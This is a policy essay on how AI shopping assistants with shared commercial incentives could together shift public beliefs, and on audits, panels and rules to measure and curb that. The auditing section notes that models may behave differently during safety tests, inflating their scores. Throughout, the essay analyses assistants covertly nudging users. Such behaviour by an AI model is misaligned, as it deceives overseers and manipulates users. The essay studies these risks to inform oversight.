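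Public dissent can shrink faster than private doubt. In the last of the experiments in which an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories, people who talked to a debunking AI became less willing to post in support of their theory. This was true on average even of those whose belief had not fallen. Participants in the second 2024 experiment also became more inclined to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory they had discussed. Both changes are welcome when the theory is false, but if the dissenters are right, fewer people will hear their reasons.

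Correcting myths about vaccines is usually worth the risk of discouraging some useful doubts. People who refuse a measles vaccine because of a myth put children at risk and are unlikely to discover a flaw in the safety data. The doubts worth protecting mostly come from people who can test them, such as researchers, doctors who report side effects, and patients who notice something odd. A chatbot can correct a myth without discouraging these people if it also tells users how strong the evidence is, what remains uncertain, and where to report a problem.

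## What oversight of single systems misses, and how to measure the whole

Somebody has to examine many systems together to tell a shared bias from shared knowledge. Most current rules instead require each company to examine its own systems. According to Premise 5, this kind of oversight does not detect correlated persuasion.

### What the present rules examine

| Rule | Unit examined | Would a 2-point push common to all ten assistants trigger it? |
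|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, yearly risk assessments | One large service | Only if the company itself rates the push as a risk |
| EU Digital Services Act, yearly cross-platform report | All large services, largely through their own reports | No, unless someone has already measured the push |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | One AI system | No, unless it manipulates or deceives and significant harm is likely |
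| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | One advanced model | Unlikely |
| AI companies' own danger thresholds | One model's abilities | No |
| Platform rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour | A network of accounts | No, without coordination and deception about who is behind it |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering correlated persuasion. Under Articles 34 and 35, the owner of any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its service's "systemic risks" every year and reduce them. These include risks to consumer protection, public health and elections. According to the legal journal eucrim, systemic risk concerns a platform's design and large-scale effects rather than individual pieces of content, so a slight lean in millions of answers could in principle count. But the Act doesn't specify how large a lean must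 be to count as a risk, and each company is the first to judge its own service. The user threshold also applies to each service separately, so ten assistants with 40 million users each would be exempt from these duties.

ChatGPT now falls under the same rules, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The duties may therefore not cover shopping advice that ChatGPT gives without searching the web.

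The Act also provides for a yearly report on all the large services together. For the second edition, adopted in July 2026, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) drew on the risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, along with audits, advertising archives and submissions from outside groups. The Board recognises something like a shared incentive, noting that business models built on engagement may lead companies to make design choices that worsen the risks. However, the report covers risks, not harm that has already happened. Persuasion that none of the companies measured will be missing from their assessments, and compiling those assessments will not reveal it.

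Some outside groups criticise the assessments for being too narrow. A German federation of women's counselling centres told the Board that companies often analyse abuse "solely within the boundaries of the platform environment", although abusers do not stay within them. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the campaign groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress between the first and second rounds in how companies treat risks to elections and public debate.

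If a significant risk concerns several large services, the Commission can invite their owners to draw up a joint code of conduct. This power suits correlated persuasion, but joining is voluntary, and someone has to notice the risk first.

The AI Act, a separate EU law, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It counts harm that accumulates over time but does not provide for adding up harm from different companies' systems. One-sided but truthful shopping advice would probably be legal.

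The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must assess four main risks, one of which is harmful manipulation, including the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. But they assess these risks one model at a time. This approach is better suited to finding a fault in a base model that several assistants share than to finding an incentive they share, because each assistant's owner may tune it to earn commissions long after the model's maker has finished testing.

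Companies' own thresholds are higher still. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its safety framework tracks. A model reaches the threshold if it could substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list that April, leaving it to other policies. Such a threshold concerns what a model could do at its most persuasive, whereas the shopping assistants are barely persuasive.

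Only the rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour apply to what many accounts do together. Meta, for example, removes networks that work together to manipulate public debate and rely on fake accounts. Such rules would not cover the ten assistants, which operate under their owners' names and do not coordinate with anyone.

None of these rules requires anyone to measure or correct a push of 2 points, so Premise 5 accurately describes the rules in late 2026.

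### A push too small for any one audit

One might expect a careful company to find the push even if no rule requires it to look. Whether it can depends on how many people it tests. The eight-week field experiment found that covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 SD. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, a randomised study with two equal groups needs a total of

*n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) / 0.034²*

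people. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. *R²* is the share of the variation in people's final answers that background data explain, such as their answers to the same questions at the start. Without background data, the study needs about 27,000 people. If the data explain 80 per cent of the variation, it needs about 5,400.

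Now suppose that the ten companies divide this work, so that each tests its own assistant on 540 people.

| How a regulator reads the results | Chance of a significant result if every assistant pushes by 0.034 SD | Chance if none does |
|---|---|---|
| One audit by itself | 14% | 5% |
| Ten audits, looking for at least one significant result | 79% | 40% |
| Ten audits, with a stricter test to avoid false alarms | 24% | 5% |
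| All 5,400 people pooled | 80% | 5% |

On average, between eight and nine of the ten audits will find no significant effect. If one company reports a significant result, it can fairly reply that ten audits of harmless assistants would produce at least one such result 40 per cent of the time. Pooling the answers from all ten audits solves this problem without recruiting more participants. But the companies would have to ask the same questions, use the same neutral comparison and give their data to someone who can combine them. Present rules do not require this.

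The total effect is also hard to infer from limits on each system. Suppose a regulator allows every assistant to push beliefs by up to 3 points in either direction. If the pushes are independent and spread evenly over that range, the average of ten will usually be within about half a point of zero. If the assistants share an incentive, all ten can push by +3 and move the whole population by 3 points while complying with the limit.

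### Harm that no single company caused

Even when a shift in opinion is proven, there may be nobody to blame for it. Imagine a referendum on whether phones must carry a ten-year guarantee. Without the assistants, 50.7 per cent would vote in favour. Ten equally popular assistants, whose owners want people to buy new phones often, together reduce support by 1.4 points, and the proposal fails with 49.3 per cent. If any one assistant had been neutral, support would have been about 49.4 per cent, still too low to pass. Each company can truthfully say that its own bias did not change the result.

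Courts have faced similar problems. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman developed a tumour after her mother took a synthetic hormone during pregnancy, but she couldn't establish which company made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that its pills did not cause the tumour. A court could divide responsibility for a shift in opinion in the same way. But an injury would be harder to identify than in such cases, because a voter whose opinion moved slightly does not know it and may not regret it.

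The need to prove coordination is another obstacle. European competition law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies, but it allows a company to respond to market conditions in the same way as its rivals. Stronger evidence that a shared incentive explains the assistants' lean therefore weakens the case that their owners conspired.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if some feature of it harms competition, even when no company has broken the law or made an agreement. After one such investigation, the airport operator BAA had to sell several airports. The authority could in principle examine how AI shopping assistants earn money, but because its test is harm to competition, a shift in beliefs would matter only as evidence of that harm.

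### Auditing answers instead of beliefs

A good reply to the argument from sample sizes is that a regulator interested in the assistants' lean can measure their answers instead of people's beliefs. An assistant can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, with no need to recruit a panel or wait eight weeks.

An auditor who gives an assistant and a neutral adviser the same questions also needs far fewer than the 9,800 per assistant that an ordinary comparison would take, because most of their answers will agree. If they disagree on only four questions in a hundred, with the assistant alone recommending a purchase on three and the adviser alone on one, about 780 questions give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lean. An audit of a single system can therefore find a bias too small for any user to notice, provided the auditor has a neutral adviser to compare it with.

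An unbiased adviser to compare an assistant against is hard to find, because the average of the other nine assistants contains the shared lean too. A better comparison is the same assistant with its commission removed, although this would not reveal a lean that came from earlier training. For some questions, the auditor can instead wait for the outcome, such as how many phones fail.

Counting recommendations also misses assistants that give balanced verdicts but one-sided reasons, so an auditor would have to score the reasons too. Answers may also depend on a user's history, in which case an auditor using new accounts will not see what regular customers see. Companies can also cheat on tests. In 2015, regulators exposed Volkswagen for selling diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. A chatbot might also behave differently during tests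 without anyone planning it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites research in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused more harmful requests in such tests, so their scores may have overstated their safety.

An audit of answers also cannot establish how far people's beliefs have moved. Users may ignore two extra recommendations in a hundred, or repeat them to their friends. But a regulator doesn't need to know exactly how a hidden commercial bias affects beliefs in order to stop it, just as a trading standards officer can act against an inaccurate scale without measuring the harm to customers. The reply therefore weakens premise 5 considerably. Correlated persuasion can escape present oversight mainly because nobody is required to look for it, and much less because it is undetectable.

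### Does making each system safe make society safe?

Several researchers argue that examining AI systems one at a time will always miss some kinds of harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work, spending and cooperation. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and institutions can drift away from what people want even while each AI system follows the goals its owner set. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

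A group led from the University of Toronto makes a narrower argument about institutions. In one of their examples, a public agency receives a million comments on a proposed rule, each polite, lawful and written with AI. No single comment does any harm, but the agency can't read them all. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argued in their February draft, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, that such risks persist even if researchers solve AI alignment. Their March draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, softened this claim by separating risks that better alignment would not affect, such as the flood of comments, from those it could reduce and those that current alignment methods help to cause.

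The Toronto group puts the narrowing of public debate in the last category. Training that rewards safe and uncontroversial answers also reduces the variety of ideas models express, and people who rely on similar models may come to describe problems in similar terms. The group does not predict that everyone will adopt one ideology. A narrower range of ideas differs from a shift in the average belief, but a test of one model can miss both.

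They also explain why the usual corrections may not work. A newspaper's rivals can read a slanted story and object to it, but conversations with an assistant are private, so a competitor or critic cannot see what it told each user. This point supports premise 5 more directly than their wider claims do. Publishing the results of shared tests would partly solve the problem.

Großmann states the general principle as "alignment does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned as a group. He cites the experiments in which groups of AI agents settled on an opinion opposite to the agents' own leaning, and another experiment in which teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. He acknowledges that none of these studies showed that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned.

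That principle applies only partly to correlated persuasion. If no system pushes users' beliefs at all, the aggregate effect is also zero. Ten assistants that advised users the way an adviser with no stake would do no harm of this kind, whereas a million honest comments could still overwhelm an agency. Making each system safe would therefore prevent correlated persuasion if "safe" meant faithful to the user and not just to the owner, and if testers allowed no lean at all. This fails in practice because companies serve their owners and every test has a tolerance.

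One objection to the wider argument is that societies adapt without anyone planning it, as they did to the printing press and the internet. The Toronto group replies that AI may leave only years for an adjustment that used to take decades, and may weaken the institutions that would have to adjust. Großmann agrees with the related view that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects still pass through people and institutions, but adds that institutions also change in response to AI. Neither reply includes measurements, but the small effects of covert persuasion in the field so far suggest that there is still time to make them.

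### The same prompts for every system

A shared test would put the same questions to every major assistant each month and publish each assistant's lean and the lean they all share. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly propose that public AI systems run several models in parallel and compare their answers to identical inputs. Comparing models exposes blind spots only where the models disagree, so the test also needs a neutral reference.

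This remedy is probably the cheapest. Ten assistants answering 780 questions five times each would produce 39,000 answers a month, and software could sort most of them. It would cost more to keep the questions secret and up to date, and to pay experts to work out neutral answers they agree on.

Financial regulators have long tested human advisers in a similar way. In 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority sent mystery shoppers to 231 meetings with investment advisers at six banks and building societies. In 11 per cent of the meetings the advice was unsuitable, and in a further 15 per cent the adviser had not gathered enough information to know whether it was suitable. The regulator tested every firm in the same way, so it could tell whether a problem was limited to one firm or common across the trade.

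Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also suggest simulating a society of AI-generated citizens to see how the range of opinion changes when most people use one model. A simulation is quick and harms nobody. But if the simulated citizens run on the same models under suspicion, they may share the bias the researchers are looking for.

### Panels with randomised access

Only a study of people can show how far their beliefs have moved. Researchers could recruit a panel, randomly assign its members to different assistants, and ask them the same questions for several years. Kulveit and colleagues also call for stronger monitoring of AI systems' influence on their users.

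For comparison, some members would need an assistant that earns nothing from sales, or the same assistant with its commercial tuning removed. If the researchers only moved people among the ten commercial assistants, they would measure how the assistants differ and miss the influence that all ten share. Companies already test new features by withholding them from some randomly chosen users, so a law could require them to keep a similar group of users on a version without commercial tuning and let outside researchers survey that group.

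The eight-week experiment paid participants $4 for each week of active use. At that rate, a panel of 5,400 would cost about $1.1 million a year, before staff and software. The panel could easily need to be larger. If only half of the people assigned to an assistant used it, the average effect would halve and the panel would need about 22,000 members. If everyone used their assigned assistant but background data explained 50 per cent of the variation instead of 80, which is likely over several years, the panel would need about 13,600.

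A panel will also tend to underestimate the total effect, because members with a neutral assistant still talk to friends who use the commercial ones. Assigning whole towns would reduce this problem but would take far more people. A cheaper method is to use differences in timing. OpenAI introduced advertising in some countries before others, so researchers could have asked people on both sides of a border the same questions before and after, much as Shapiro did with antidepressant adverts. The first survey would have to take place before the adverts start, because researchers couldn't collect that baseline later.

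The cooperation that such panels need has precedents. Meta let outside academics change some users' feeds during the 2020 election. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest services, and the European Board for Digital Services expects future reports to draw on that data. However, access to data does not include a right to run experiments, and Meta's cooperation was voluntary.

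### Changing what companies earn

Regulators can also remove the incentive to persuade. A law could bar an assistant's owner from earning more when the assistant recommends a purchase, or require a fee that does not depend on what the user does. Such a law would not have to define the correct opinion about old phones, and officials could enforce it by reading contracts and accounts instead of conversations.

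From the end of 2012, Britain barred financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose products they recommended to ordinary savers, so advisers had to charge their clients instead. A later review for the regulator found that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commissions. But many people with small savings did not want to pay for advice and went without it. Similarly, if advertising and commissions pay for free AI assistants, a strict ban on that funding could leave some people with a worse assistant or none.

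The history of tobacco advertising suggests that partial rules may achieve little. If a law banned commissions but allowed adverts beside answers, companies would still gain by steering conversations towards shopping. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that limits on AI become more tempting to evade the more profit companies give up by following them. Rules also cannot remove some incentives, such as every AI company's gain from public trust in AI.

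Taiwan has regulated conduct without ruling on opinions. In 2024, when adverts impersonating public figures were spreading on social media, the government convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online discussion rooms. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the citizens favoured making platforms liable for such adverts and labelling unsigned ones, and did not propose policing content more generally. A law followed with support from several parties, and impersonation adverts fell by 94 per cent within a year. Slanted answers from AI assistants are harder to define than fake identities, but a similar assembly could decide which payments an assistant's owner may accept.

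### Counting interests as well as owners

Many countries limit how much of the media one owner may control. German law presumes that a broadcaster has too much power over opinion once its channels reach 30 per cent of the television audience. A test like this would catch a hidden operator running all ten assistants, but it would miss ten independent companies with 10 per cent each, which would look diverse even if they all gained from the same belief.

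A better test would measure concentration by interest as well as by owner. One standard measure adds up the squares of the market shares. For ten equal companies this is 10 × 10², or 1,000, which regulators consider low. If all ten earn commission on sales, grouping them by that interest gives a single share of 100 per cent and a score of 10,000, the maximum. If a repair firm and a paid service without adverts each took a fifth of the market, the score would fall to 60² + 20² + 20², or 4,400. A regulator could use such figures when deciding whether to allow a merger or support a new entrant.

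Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies buy AI from several providers and make it easy to switch. This protects an agency from one company's quirks, but by the same reasoning the agency should also check that its suppliers do not all profit from the same advice.

Comparing different kinds of influence is difficult. In 2006 Germany's media concentration commission opposed the publisher Axel Springer's takeover of the television group ProSiebenSat.1. It converted the reach of Springer's newspapers into an equivalent share of the television audience and calculated a combined share of about 42 per cent. The courts later ruled the decision unlawful. Converting chatbot conversations into newspaper readers would be at least as contentious.

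### Supervising the whole system

Bank supervisors learned in the crisis of 2007–08 that checking each bank separately was not enough. When prices fell, each bank could protect itself by selling assets, but when many banks sold the same assets at once, prices fell further and all of them were in more danger. Governments then set up bodies to watch the system as a whole, including the European Systemic Risk Board. Supervisors now test dozens of European banks against the same hypothetical recession so they can compare and add up the results.

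For AI assistants, the equivalent would be an office that runs the shared test, combines the companies' data and publishes an estimate of how far the assistants shift beliefs in the same direction. The European Board for Digital Services could do this work, since it already brings national regulators together and issues a yearly report. It would need staff who can run experiments, and probably the legal power to require companies to answer the same questions.

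The comparison with banking also suggests that an office for AI should have modest powers. The European Systemic Risk Board can issue warnings and recommendations but can't give orders to banks. Authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they haven't. An office for AI could likewise publish its findings and leave any action to consumer or competition authorities. The main difference is that there is an agreed unit for measuring a bank's losses but no agreed definition of a neutral belief.

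### The danger of governments policing opinion

This lack of agreement leads to the most serious objection to measuring the whole, which is that whoever chooses the neutral reference decides which opinions count as pushed. A government that disliked what most chatbots told people about vaccines, elections or its own record could call their agreement correlated persuasion and order a correction. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if states become the main judges of acceptable expression, they gain unprecedented power over how citizens understand the world. Großmann cites a paper arguing that censors can also use AI alignment methods.

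A government order can create the correlated persuasion that a regulator is supposed to prevent. If the state tells all ten assistants to lean 2 points its way, the law makes every system push in the same direction, and users have no neutral rival to switch to. China's 2023 rules for generative AI already require public services to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, a July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality, which leaves officials to interpret what is neutral.

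Even well-meant rules on balance can be used against political opponents. From 1949 to 1987, the American fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. In the 1960s, Democratic Party operatives organised complaints under it to pressure right-wing radio stations. The regulator dropped the doctrine, arguing that it discouraged stations from covering controversial issues at all.

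This objection is much stronger against some remedies than others. A rule about commissions applies whatever an assistant says, so it gives officials little influence over opinions. Publishing test results is riskier, because officials can use them to pressure companies even without legal powers. Universities and consumer groups in several countries could run the tests independently, with open methods, so that no government controls the neutral reference. They could also limit that reference to questions that events will settle, such as whether a phone fails. On questions of value, they could publish how the assistants answer without calling any answer correct. Binding limits on an assistant's political lean would be the most dangerous remedy, and the small political effects measured so far do not justify them.

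Companies already decide how their assistants answer and have their own interest in the result, so leaving everything to them is not neutral either. But people can compare companies and sometimes switch, whereas they cannot easily leave a government. Regulators could therefore begin with commercial advice, where the shared incentive is clearest and a mistaken rule would harm free debate least.
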